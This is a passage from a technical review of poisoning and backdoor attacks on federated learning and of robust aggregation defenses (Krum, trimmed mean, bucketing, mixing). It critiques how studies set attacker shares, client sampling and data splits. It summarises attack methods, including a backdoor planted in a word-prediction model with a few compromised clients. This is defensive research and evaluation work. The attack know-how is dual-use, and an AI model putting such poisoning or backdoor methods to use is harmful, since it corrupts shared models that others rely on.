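How reassuring these results are depends on how accuracy is measured. Shejwalkar and colleagues define accuracy under attack as the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. If the model reaches 80% by round 300, but the server picks a malicious client in round 301 and the model never recovers, the recorded accuracy is still 80%. Their attack on plain averaging multiplies the malicious update by as much as 10²⁰, and they write that a single malicious client, once selected, prevents any further learning. At the rates in the table, the chance of at least one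 such update during training is about 92% for FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 and 71% for Purchase, so most of these runs probably ended with a ruined model. The reported numbers are fair for a server that keeps old copies of the model and has some way to measure their accuracy, because it could go back to the best one. A server that uses the final model would do much worse.

The results for robust rules don't depend on this. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack within the limits reduced accuracy by more than 1 point on any of the three datasets. Even with 1% of clients malicious, most attacks reduced it by less than 1 point. To check for slow damage, Shejwalkar and colleagues also trained for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients poisoning their updates. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and norm clipping lost less than 5%. However, in the paper's description of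 Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, the server knows how many malicious clients are in each round, which makes their results look somewhat better.

They conclude that norm clipping is enough in production. It also takes much less computation than Krum, which has to compare every pair of updates. In a round of 5,000 clients, that means about 12.5 million comparisons of vectors that may have millions of entries each.

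### A test with 342,477 clients

Khan and colleagues tested the Fang attack against plain averaging on the Stack Overflow language task described earlier. The attack did serious damage when 20% of the clients were malicious, but that is more than 68,000 devices, which they consider impractical. The damage shrank as they lowered the percentage and vanished below a threshold, which they give as 5% in one place and 2% in another, so 2% is the safer reading. Even 2% is 200 times the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues give for model poisoning.

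Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that plain averaging is robust at a large scale. That is hard to reconcile with Blanchard and colleagues' proof that a single malicious client can set the mean to any value. With 2% of clients malicious, a round of 50 includes one on average, and 64% of rounds include at least one. Malicious clients could therefore have set the mean in about 950 of the 1,500 rounds. If they had, the model would almost certainly have been damaged.

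Plain averaging probably withstood the attack because Fang and colleagues designed the attack to get past rules such as the trimmed mean, so it keeps malicious updates close to honest ones. An attacker who faces plain averaging has no reason to do that. The server's Adam optimizer may also have helped, since it takes smaller steps for parameters whose recent updates were large. The experiment shows that plain averaging withstands this attack at small percentages of malicious clients, but it doesn't test cruder attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues sent enormous updates and measured some damage even at 0.01%.

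### Hospitals, fake accounts and backdoors

The low limits have three gaps.

The 0.01% limit can't apply to institutions. With at most 100 clients, the smallest possible attacker holds 1%, and one malicious hospital among five holds 20%. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning is impractical in cross-silo systems because contracts bind the institutions, professionals maintain their software, and an intruder would have to stay inside for the whole of training, whereas the large data thefts in the news were short-lived. They therefore test only data poisoning by the institutions' own users, such as bank customers who submit false records. In their simulations of 50 institutions, the malicious users did no damage, even with plain averaging, whether they were placed in a few institutions or spread evenly across all of them.

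But their introduction names competing banks as an example of clients that don't trust one another, and a bank that wants a joint model to fail could attack it without an outside intruder. A client can also send bad updates unintentionally. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a server looking for bad updates can't distinguish a deliberate untargeted attack from an arbitrary system failure. It is easy to imagine one hospital in ten having a broken data pipeline. Testing cross-silo systems with 10% or 20% of clients malicious therefore remains reasonable.

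The limits also assume that every malicious client is a real device that somebody bought or hijacked. Fake clients, which only pretend to be devices, could be far cheaper. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep them out, and say that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that before it deploys federated learning. They cite a news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019. Fake accounts on that scale must be cheap, although an account is easier to fake than a phone that passes Android's integrity checks. Fake clients also have no real data with which to imitate honest training. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) describe an intermediate attacker, who compromises a few real clients, trains a generative model on their data and uses the synthetic data to build a stronger attack. The realistic percentage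 of malicious clients therefore depends on how well the server checks who is taking part, which papers rarely describe.

Finally, the limits come from untargeted attacks, which have to degrade the model for everybody, while a backdoor only has to change its behavior on a few inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defenses, though in their own tests it did little untargeted damage even to an undefended system. By enlarging their malicious updates, Bagdasaryan and colleagues got a backdoor to work half the time in a word-prediction task with only 8 of 80,000 participants compromised (0.01%). Attackers who could only poison data needed 400. At least against plain averaging, then, a backdoor can succeed within the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set.

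### How many malicious clients end up in a round

A defense has to cope with the malicious clients in each round's sample, and their number varies by chance. If the server picks n of the N clients at random, the chance that exactly k of them are malicious follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(k) = C(M, k) · C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the selections with k malicious and n − k honest clients, and the denominator counts all possible selections. The table applies the formula to a common setup with 100 clients, 10 of them selected per round.

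| Malicious clients in the round | M = 10 | M = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 10% |
| Three or more | 6% | 32% |
| Four or more | 0.8% | 11% |
| Five or more | 0.07% | 2.5% |

With M = 20, a round has two malicious clients on average, but a third of all rounds have three or more. In those rounds, a defense set to f = 2 faces more attackers than it was set to handle. Raising f only partly solves this, because Krum requires 2f + 2 < n. With ten clients, f can be at most 3, and 11% of rounds still exceed that. In 2.5% of rounds, at least half of the selected clients are malicious, so the median and the trimmed mean have no honest majority to rely on either. The chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds is about 92%.

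"20% malicious clients" describes a different test when all 100 clients take part than when the server selects only 10 each round. With all 100, the defense faces exactly 20 malicious updates in every round, but with 10 selected, the number of malicious updates can range from zero to a majority.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) analyze FedAvg with a robust aggregation rule in place of the mean. They give a condition on the number of clients sampled per round that is sufficient for the method to converge almost as well as possible. They also find that past a threshold, sampling more clients improves accuracy less and less.

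A standard bound for random samples gives an idea of the sizes involved. Let b = M/N be the malicious share overall, a the share at which the defense breaks, T the number of rounds and δ the acceptable chance that any round reaches that share. It is enough to select

n ≥ ln(T/δ) / D, where D = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

If b = 0.2, a = 0.5, T = 2,000 and δ = 0.01, then D is about 0.223 and n is 55. With 55 clients per round, there is at least a 99% probability that honest clients outnumber malicious ones in all 2,000 rounds. With 10 per round, about 50 of the 2,000 rounds would lack an honest majority. The number of rounds has little effect on n because n grows with the logarithm of T. Ten times as many rounds would raise n from 55 to 66.

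Shejwalkar and colleagues found that, with robust rules, changing the number of clients selected per round made no noticeable difference. They tested this with 1% of clients malicious, so rounds with too many malicious clients were very rare. Their result is consistent with the theory, but it shouldn't be extended to simulations with 20% malicious clients and ten clients per round.

### Attackers who are always selected

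In many simulations, researchers choose which rounds the malicious clients join instead of leaving it to random sampling. This is true of the single-round, fixed-interval and continuous attacks that Dao and colleagues found in backdoor papers.

Participation patterns differ a lot in how much they help the attacker. If one of ten clients is malicious in every tenth round, and none are in the other rounds, the attacker supplies 1% of all updates. Random selection with 1% of clients malicious would give the same average, so the fixed schedule mainly removes chance variation. Attacking in a single round also assumes little, except that the attacker chooses the round, whereas in practice the server decides when a client takes part. Continuous participation helps the attacker much more. Four malicious clients in every ten-client round is what an attacker controlling 40% of all clients would get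 on average.

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticize fixed participation with two calculations. Both use the setup in which 10 of 100 clients take part in each round, and both need some correction.

They first calculate that an attacker must control 71 clients to have at least four in a round with 99% probability. That is correct if the server can pick the same client twice in a round. Real servers don't do that, and the formula above then gives 69. This difference is small, and the 99% requirement is more debatable, since an attacker doesn't need four clients in nearly every round. With 20 malicious clients, the server picks four or more of them in 11% of rounds, which may be enough for a patient attacker.

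Their second calculation concerns an attack that lasts five rounds. If the server selects 10% of clients, they write, the chance is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, "almost impossible". This is the chance that one particular client is selected five times in a row, but when malicious clients work together, a different one can take part each time. With M = 10, a round has at least one malicious client 67% of the time, and five successive rounds each have one about 13% of the time. With M = 20, the latter figure is about 61%. In a 300-round attack like the ones Dao and colleagues ran, with 10 malicious clients among 100, about 200 rounds would include an attacker. Attacks that last many rounds are therefore quite possible under random selection, provided that they still work when some rounds have no attacker and the malicious clients taking part change.

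Some attacks fail when the server selects clients at random. The original paper on the distributed backdoor attack, which splits its trigger among the attackers, had the server select them at the same time. If four of 100 clients are attackers, the chance that a random round of ten includes all four is about 1 in 18,700. Dao and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with random selection, 10 malicious clients and plain averaging. Near the end of the attack, it succeeded 37.8% of the time, against 58.2% for an ordinary fixed trigger of the same size. On FEMNIST it succeeded 0.2% of the time, against 65.2%. When they selected attackers as the original paper did, the attack became stronger and lasted longer. A defense may therefore look good against distributed backdoors under random selection only because the attack wasn't working.

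### Idealized and practical settings compared

Chen and colleagues built a software framework, TFLlib, to measure how far idealized simulations exaggerate the danger of poisoning. They trained on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, with 100 clients and 10 selected at random per round. The share of malicious clients was 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10%. They ran up to six backdoor attacks, for 2,000 rounds on images and 500 on text and tabular data. The server used plain averaging with no defense because, they argue, most real platforms do the same. Their survey of nine industrial platforms lists a robust aggregation rule for only two, IBM's and Alibaba's.

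In the ideal setting, clients have similar data, equally fast hardware and reliable connections. In the practical setting, the data follows a Dirichlet partition with alpha at 0.9, some clients train less because their devices are slow, and some fail to deliver their updates. FEMNIST keeps its natural split by writer in both settings.

In the ideal setting, several attacks looked almost equally strong across datasets, with success rates near the maximum on many of them. In the practical setting, the results depended heavily on the dataset. On Texas100, a table of hospital records, an attack that uses rare inputs as its trigger kept working while three others did much worse. On Purchase100, the distributed attack reached a high success rate at only one share of malicious clients, and at that share the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which any operator would notice. On CIFAR-10 and both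 text datasets, several attacks remained strong. Chen and colleagues plot the success rates as curves but give no overall figure for the gap between the two settings.

They conclude that idealized evaluations substantially overestimate the risk, and they attribute this partly to attackers no longer taking part in every round. Their experiment doesn't establish that explanation. As they define the two settings, they differ only in data, devices and connections, and they state that malicious clients go through the same random selection as everyone else. To measure the effect of participation, they would have to change only how the server picks the attackers, as Dao and colleagues did for the distributed backdoor.

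Another difficulty is the attack that replaces the shared model by sending a greatly enlarged update. Chen and colleagues rule out enlarged updates as impractical because they hurt ordinary accuracy, but they still include this attack, which was among those that did badly on tabular data. They leave the scaling factors for a later release. If they switched the scaling off, they removed what makes the attack work.

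These papers also call very different attackers "practical." The table shows the settings and the expected number of malicious updates the server receives per round.

| Source | Clients | Selected per round | Malicious share | Malicious updates per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier untargeted work, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues | 50 to 100 | All | 20% to 50% | 10 to 50 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, FEMNIST, model poisoning | 34,000 | 50 | 0.01% | 0.005 |
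| Khan and colleagues, Stack Overflow | 342,477 | 50 | Up to 20% | Up to 10 |
| Dao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 | 10 | 1% to 10% | 0.1 to 1 |

Chen and colleagues' practical attacker controls a share of clients 100 to 1,000 times as large as the share Shejwalkar and colleagues consider possible for model poisoning. This is partly because a simulation with 100 clients can't test a share below 1%. Testing smaller shares requires simulating thousands of clients, which takes more computing time.

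### What the attacker knows about honest updates

An attacker who wants to hide among honest updates has to know roughly what they look like. By default, Khan and colleagues let the attacker see every client's update. Shejwalkar and colleagues let the attacker see only the data on the compromised devices, because nobody could read every client's data in a real system. Dao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the other clients or the aggregation rule.

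Chen and colleagues object to attacks, such as Min-Max, that need the current round's honest updates, because a malicious client would have to wait for the slowest honest client before computing its own update and would risk missing the deadline. In TFLlib, malicious clients see only each other's past updates.

An attacker who can't see honest clients' updates can estimate them by having the malicious clients train honestly on their own data and treating the results as a sample. Malicious clients that the server didn't select can also contribute, because a selected one can pass them the current model. The estimate improves with the number of malicious clients. Twenty of them yield 20 sample updates, enough for a usable mean and standard deviation of each parameter. With only one, the attacker can't compute a standard deviation. At 0.01% of 34,000 FEMNIST clients, the attacker has about three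 clients with around 20 images each.

When the attacker controls a smaller share of clients, it submits fewer malicious updates and estimates the honest ones less accurately. A simulation that lowers the share to 1% but still gives the attacker every honest update captures only the first effect. Full knowledge is still useful as a worst case. A defense that withstands an attacker who sees every update should also withstand one who has to guess, but a defense that fails this test might still withstand a real attacker.

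### Defenses that need to see the same client again

Random selection also affects the information available to the defense. FLDetector and FedRecover both rely on each client's past updates, so they work best when the same clients take part repeatedly.

In the Stack Overflow setup, each client has about a 0.015% chance of being in a given round. Over all 1,500 rounds, only about 2% of clients take part more than once, and those who return may have been away for hundreds of rounds. Khan and colleagues therefore left FLDetector and FedRecover out of their cross-device test. The same problem occurs at much smaller scales. When 10 of 100 clients are selected per round, FLDetector has, on average, an update from the previous round to predict from for only one of the ten. This problem does not appear in tests where all clients take part in every round.

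## How does uneven data across clients change the result?

Most defenses look for malicious updates among those that lie far from the rest. How well this works depends on how far apart the honest updates are, and that depends largely on how similar the clients' data is.

In the earlier example with five clients, the honest updates were 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, with a mean of 1.05. Suppose the malicious fifth client copies the lowest of them. Krum with f = 1 then returns 0.9, which is a little low but does no harm. Now suppose the honest clients have different kinds of data and send −0.6, 0.6, 1.8 and 2.4. The mean is still 1.05, but if the fifth client again copies the lowest update, Krum returns −0.6 and the model moves in the wrong direction. The server can't filter out the malicious update by inspecting it, since an honest client sent the same one.

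*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes the mimic attack, in which all the malicious clients copy one honest client. In tests on MNIST with 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, Krum reached 90.4% accuracy when the clients had similar data and 37.3% when they didn't. Plain averaging stayed at about 93% in both cases, because the attack only made the copied client count six times instead of once.

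Other attacks also do more damage when honest updates vary more. ALIE shifts malicious updates by a multiple of the honest updates' standard deviation, so if the standard deviation doubles, the attack does twice the damage and the malicious updates are no easier to detect.

A defense can fail even when there is no attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues describe an odd number of clients that each hold either 1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers. The mean is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return 1 or −1. They also split MNIST unevenly across 20 honest clients and made each successive digit rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, a model that scores below 90% here has learned only the two or three most common digits. Such a model could score above 80% only if the test images were as imbalanced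 as the training images, so a high score here doesn't show that a model can recognize most digits.

### How researchers split a dataset unevenly

The two most popular ways of dealing out a dataset such as MNIST or CIFAR-10 unevenly are the Dirichlet partition and the Fang partition.

The Dirichlet distribution produces random shares that add up to 1 and become more unequal as alpha gets smaller. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) uses one version of the partition. For each class, the researcher draws a share for every client and gives each client that share of the class's images. Clients end up with different mixtures of classes and different amounts of data.

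The Fang partition takes its name from the first author of *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), the paper that introduced the Fang attack. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) describes the steps. With L classes, the researcher divides the clients at random into L groups, one per class. An image of class h goes to group h with probability p, often called the bias, and to each of the other groups with probability (1 − p)/(L − 1). Within the group, the image goes to a random client. (Khan and colleagues write the second probability as p/(L − 1), which must be a slip, because the probabilities would then add up to 2p.)

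The table shows the data a client receives under each method when CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, are divided among 100 clients. The figures follow from the definitions.

| Partition | Images of a given class | Images in total |
|---|---|---|
| Fang, p = 0.1 | 50 | About 500 |
| Fang, p = 0.5 | 250 of the group's class, 28 of each other class | About 500 |
| Fang, p = 0.9 | 450 of the group's class, 5 or 6 of each other class | About 500 |
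| Dirichlet, alpha = 0.5 | 50 on average, standard deviation 70 | 500 on average, standard deviation 220 |
| Dirichlet, alpha = 0.1 | 50 on average, standard deviation 150 | 500 on average, standard deviation 474 |

At an alpha of 0.1, a client gets less than one image of a given class more than half the time. One client might have 400 images of frogs, 70 of trucks and 2 of cats, while another has 1,100 images in total and a third has 30.

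The same alpha can also mean different things in different papers. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) multiplies alpha by each class's overall share before drawing a separate mixture of classes for each client. With ten equally common classes, an alpha of 0.5 becomes 0.05 per class. The share of a given class then has a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points across clients, compared with 12 when 0.5 is applied to each class directly. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) uses the same method and gives every client exactly 500 images. A paper that reports only "Dirichlet, alpha = 0.5" doesn't give another group enough information to reproduce the split.

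Some datasets don't need an artificial split because their data comes from separate people. Khan and colleagues describe FEMNIST as having 671,585 images in 62 classes from 3,400 writers, or about 200 images per writer. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* also uses HAR (motion-sensor recordings) and CelebA (celebrity photographs) without splitting them artificially.

### Fang clients and Dirichlet clients compared

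Khan and colleagues compared the Fang and Dirichlet partitions on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. Under the Fang partition, nearly all clients had about 500 images and, except at a bias of 0.9, images of every class. Under the Dirichlet partition, the numbers of images and classes per client varied widely, as they do in real datasets.

Khan and colleagues also counted each client's images per class and plotted the counts with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. At bias values above 0.2, the Fang clients formed separate clusters, and clients within a cluster had almost the same data. They describe the Fang partition as even locally and uneven globally, and the Dirichlet partition as uneven at both levels. They conclude that Dirichlet clients are more realistic. That is convincing for the amounts of data and the mixture of classes, but neither method reproduces differences in handwriting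 between clients, since both deal out images from a shared pool.

They then trained on FashionMNIST, using the trimmed mean to defend against the Fang attack, which is separate from the Fang partition. The last row is the difference between the two rows above it.

| | Fang, p = 0.1 | Fang, p = 0.9 | Dirichlet, alpha = 0.5 | Dirichlet, alpha = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 89% | 84% | 88% | 86% |
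| Accuracy under the Fang attack | 84% | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| Attack impact, in points | 5 | 9 | 8 | 27 |

An optimized-perturbation attack did even more damage in the most uneven Dirichlet setting, where accuracy fell to 51%. FedRecover also got worse as the data became more uneven, under both partitions. In Khan and colleagues' results, the gap between its final accuracy and the accuracy without an attack grew from about 7 points at a Fang bias of 0.3 to 12.6 points at 0.7. With Dirichlet data, the gap grew from 8.2 points at an alpha of 0.7 to 13.3 points at 0.3.

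Data becomes more uneven as the bias rises or alpha falls. Alpha can be any positive number. With L classes, the bias normally runs from 1/L, where the data is even, to 1, where each group has a class to itself. A bias of 0.1 therefore means even data in a dataset with ten classes, but in one with 100 classes it gives a client eleven times as many examples of its group's class as of any other.

One way to compare the Fang and Dirichlet partitions is to measure how much the share of a given class varies from client to client. With ten classes, the standard deviation of that share under the Fang partition is (p − 0.1)/3, where p is the bias. This is about 13 percentage points at a bias of 0.5 and 27 at 0.9. For the Dirichlet partition, it is about 12 points at an alpha of 0.5 and 21 at 0.1. By this measure, the Fang clients at 0.9 were more uneven than the Dirichlet clients at 0.1, which fits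 their lower accuracy without an attack. But the attack did three times as much damage to the Dirichlet clients.

Khan and colleagues attribute the damage to the greater unevenness of the Dirichlet partition, which scatters the honest updates and makes malicious ones harder to detect. The calculation suggests that uneven class mixtures aren't the whole explanation. The Dirichlet clients also differed in size and didn't come in groups of near-copies. The experiment changed all three at once, so it can't show which difference mattered. A fairer comparison would match the two partitions on class mixture and then vary client sizes separately.

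The groups in the Fang partition could also cause problems for particular defenses. FoolsGold, which penalizes similar updates, might mistake ten honest clients with nearly the same data for ten attackers working together.

Other studies mostly agree that uneven data helps attackers. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) explains that honest updates are less diverse when data is even, which leaves existing attacks less room. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) tested attacks on a form of federated learning in which clients send rankings instead of numerical updates. With 20% of the clients malicious, its new attack did more damage to MNIST models as the data became more uneven. In *XFED* (2026), by contrast, an attack in which malicious clients don't coordinate had about the same impact on MNIST and Purchase at every Fang bias from 0.1 to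 0.9. The tests included the median as well as plain averaging, which has no defense for an attacker to evade.

### The error that no aggregation rule can remove

Better aggregation rules can't solve this problem completely, because an unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data, and the server can't always tell which.

Suppose ten hospitals train a model with a single parameter, and the server knows that at most two of them are malicious. Two hospitals send updates that pull the parameter toward 4, and the other eight pull it toward 0. If the two are malicious, the right value is 0. But they may be honest hospitals with unusual patients, and two of the other eight may be malicious. Then six honest hospitals pull toward 0 and two pull toward 4, so the right value is their average, 1. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it can't tell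 which value is right. Choosing 0.5 keeps the largest possible error as small as it can be, but the result is still off by 0.5 in either case, and more training won't reduce that error.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version of this. The smallest possible error grows in proportion to the malicious share of clients and to the variance of the honest clients' gradients. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, then gave a more precise result. They measure how uneven the data is with two numbers, G and B, for which the following must hold at every possible setting of the model:

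average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖g‖²

Here gᵢ is honest client i's gradient on all its data, g is the mean of the honest gradients, and the average is over the honest clients. G measures the disagreement between clients that remains at the best model, where g is zero. B measures how quickly the disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point. Earlier theory used only G, a fixed limit that fails even for simple problems. If one client's gradient is θ and another's is always 0, the average on the left is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ does.

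With f malicious clients among n, all taking part, no algorithm can guarantee a good model unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and even then its error can be as large as

ε = (1/8μ) · G² · f / (n − (2 + B²) · f)

Loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and the error ε is how far the honest clients' average loss is above its minimum. The number μ is a lower bound on how steeply the loss curves upward from its lowest point. The proof covers strongly convex losses, and there is a similar limit on how small the gradient can get for the more complicated losses of neural networks.

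For the hospitals, n = 10 and f = 2. If each hospital's loss is half the squared distance between the parameter and the value it prefers, then μ = 1 and B = 0. When six of the honest hospitals prefer 0 and the other two prefer 4, G² = 3. The formula then gives ε = (1/8) · 3 · 2/6 = 0.125, which equals the loss from being wrong by 0.5.

In a simulation with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and μ = 1, the unavoidable error is 0.042 · G² when B = 0 and 0.125 · G² when B² = 2. When B² reaches 3, the algorithm can no longer guarantee anything, because the breaking point, 1/(2 + B²), has fallen to 20%, the share of clients that are malicious. More uneven data therefore raises the unavoidable error gradually at first and can then push a defense past its breaking point, even with the same number of malicious clients.

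Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues tested defenses on MNIST with each client holding images of only one digit. They used ten honest clients and one to nine malicious ones that sent updates with reversed signs. Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, even with extra protection. The older theory allowed for almost half. The formula gives a limit of a quarter when B² is 2.

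If a model is big enough to fit every client's data, every honest client's gradient is zero at the best model, so G is zero and the lower limit on the error disappears. Karimireddy and colleagues think this holds in most realistic settings because modern networks have so many parameters. But B can still be large, and no model can fit all the data when clients give different labels to the same input. The theory also covers loss on the training data, not accuracy on new examples.

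### Mixing the updates first

One response is to make the honest updates more alike before applying a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups (usually pairs) and gives the averages to Krum, the median or another rule. Averaging in pairs halves the variance between honest updates but can double the malicious share. With 5 malicious clients among 25 (20%), the server forms 13 groups, and in the worst case 5 of them (38%) contain a malicious update.

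The table shows accuracy on unevenly split MNIST with and without bucketing in pairs. Centered clipping starts from a guess at the mean and limits each update's distance from that guess.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
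| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing helped Krum and both medians a lot, but none of them did better than plain averaging. A test with only the mimic attack can't show the benefit of a robust rule, because the attack specifically targets those rules.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fixing by Mixing* that bucketing is unreliable in the worst case because its groups are random. They propose nearest-neighbor mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself. In the example with −0.6, 0.6, 1.8, 2.4 and a copy of −0.6, n − f is 4, and mixing changes the five values to 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 1.05 and 1.05. Krum now returns 0.3 instead of −0.6, so the model moves in the right direction. However, the median falls from 0.6 to 0.3, further from the honest mean of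 1.05, so mixing doesn't improve every rule on every set of updates.

They tested both methods on MNIST with a Dirichlet alpha of 0.1 and 17 clients, 4 of them malicious. The table gives each rule's lowest accuracy across five attacks, with accuracy measured as the highest value reached during training. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbor mixing |
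|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Bucketing made the geometric median worse in Allouah, Gupta and colleagues' tests, although it had helped in Karimireddy and colleagues' tests. The results probably differ partly because Allouah, Gupta and colleagues optimized two of their attacks, including ALIE. With bucketing, the median and the trimmed mean gave identical results, as they should. Seventeen clients make nine groups, and if the trimmed mean has to cut four values at each end, only the median is left.

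The theory behind nearest-neighbor mixing explains less of this success than it might seem to. They rate each rule by a coefficient κ. The squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). As f becomes small compared with n, the trimmed mean's κ shrinks toward zero, but Krum's and the median's don't, so those two rules can miss the honest mean by a wide margin even with very few attackers. They prove that mixing brings κ down to at most

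8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

That is lower than the original κ only if fewer than a ninth of the clients are malicious. In the experiment above, nearly a quarter were malicious, so the proof does not guarantee the improvement measured there. The server also needs a value for f and has to compare every pair of updates, as it does for Krum.

### What one level of unevenness can hide

In Karimireddy and colleagues' runs without attackers, the five aggregation rules were within about 1 point of each other on even data and more than 18 points apart on uneven data. Krum was slightly behind the geometric median on even data but 7 points ahead on uneven data. A benchmark with only even data would have shown almost no difference between the rules and would have ranked Krum below the geometric median.

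Adding one uneven split, as Zhang and colleagues do, is an improvement, but it doesn't show where a defense breaks. On FashionMNIST, the trimmed mean had 80% accuracy under attack at an alpha of 0.5, but 59% at 0.1. A researcher who tested only the milder setting could truthfully report that the defense handles uneven data. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues used an alpha of 0.1 on MNIST but milder values of 1 and 10 on CIFAR-10, because the task was harder. Readers therefore can't assume that "uneven data" means the same degree of unevenness on two datasets, even within one paper.

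*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) offers a more informative format. The software trains models at several levels of unevenness with several numbers of malicious clients, and shows the accuracies as a grid. The grid shows how many attackers a defense tolerates at each level of unevenness, which is the relationship that the formula with B² describes. This takes many more training runs, and each cell should also include several random splits because results can vary a lot between them. In Allouah, Gupta and colleagues' MNIST tests, Krum with bucketing averaged 56% accuracy against swapped labels, with a standard deviation of 19 points over five runs.

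### Differences in features, quality and quantity

Both partitions mainly change which labels each client has. Chen and colleagues note that clients' data can also differ in features, quality and quantity. In their example, large hospitals have more data than small ones and misdiagnose fewer patients, and people with different diseases choose different hospitals. Their experiments, however, vary only the labels, except on FEMNIST.

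Features can differ across clients even when the classes are the same, as with handwriting from different people or images from different manufacturers' scanners. Natural datasets such as FEMNIST can include these differences, but an artificial split of MNIST can't, because each client's sevens are a random sample of all the sevens in the dataset.

Differences in data quality are probably the hardest kind of unevenness for a defense to handle. A clinic that misdiagnoses a fifth of its patients trains on wrong labels, so its updates look much like those of an attacker who swaps a fifth of the labels. Removing the clinic might improve the model, but it would also exclude an honest participant. A simulation could test this by adding label errors to some honest clients' data and counting how often the defense removes those clients.

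Some Dirichlet splits vary how much data each client has, but they usually vary the labels at the same time. Quantity alone can affect a defense. With FedAvg, a client with more data takes more local steps and usually moves further from the shared model, so norm clipping is more likely to shrink its update, even though that update is based on more data. In Chen and colleagues' model of slow devices, clients with more data make fewer passes over it, which roughly cancels this effect.

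## How do the dataset, the model and the training algorithm change the result?

Some learning tasks are so easy that a model stays accurate under attack whether or not the server uses a defense. An image classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest, so an attack makes a correct answer wrong only if it eliminates the right class's lead. Suppose poisoning lowers the right class's score by 3 points. If that class usually leads by 10, as it might on handwritten digits, accuracy hardly changes. If it usually leads by 2, as it might on small color photographs, most answers become wrong, even with the same attack and defense.

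### The same defense on harder images

Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean in FedAvg with 20% of clients malicious. The Fang attack reduced accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST and by up to 50% on CIFAR-10, though they don't say whether 50% means percentage points or half of the original accuracy. In a separate run with AlexNet, an older image network, the attack cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 70.8% to 42.7%, a loss of 28 points, or 40% of the original. The defense failed on CIFAR-10 by any of these figures. On FEMNIST, accuracy fell from 82% to 66%.

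A good result on MNIST is weak evidence for the trimmed mean. Attacks can still succeed on MNIST, though, and those in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark reduced accuracy to about 60%. Researchers can check whether the defense preserved accuracy by attacking plain averaging on the same dataset. If the undefended model also keeps its accuracy, the experiment provides no evidence about the defense. This check needs an attack suited to plain averaging, because the Fang attack limits how much it alters updates so that it can get past robust aggregation rules.

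FLDetector's results vary even more by dataset. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, with slight noise added to the images or labels, it caught every malicious client and removed no honest ones, but on FEMNIST it caught no malicious clients. Khan and colleagues explain that honest updates differ more from one another on FEMNIST, which makes malicious ones harder to detect. However, FEMNIST comes divided by writer, and their standard setup for it has 300 clients instead of 100, so the difficulty of the images may not be the main cause.

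The dataset can also reverse the ranking of two defenses. In Dao and colleagues' tests against a fixed trigger, 83% of the updates that Multi-Krum discarded on CIFAR-10 were malicious, against 7% for DeepSight. On FEMNIST, the share was 26% for Multi-Krum and 58% for DeepSight, which also caught 94% of the malicious updates there. However, the dataset was not the only difference, because the CIFAR-10 runs used a ResNet-18, an artificial data split and 10 clients per round, while the FEMNIST runs used the much smaller LeNet, a natural split and 30 clients per round.

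### Fast and slow training

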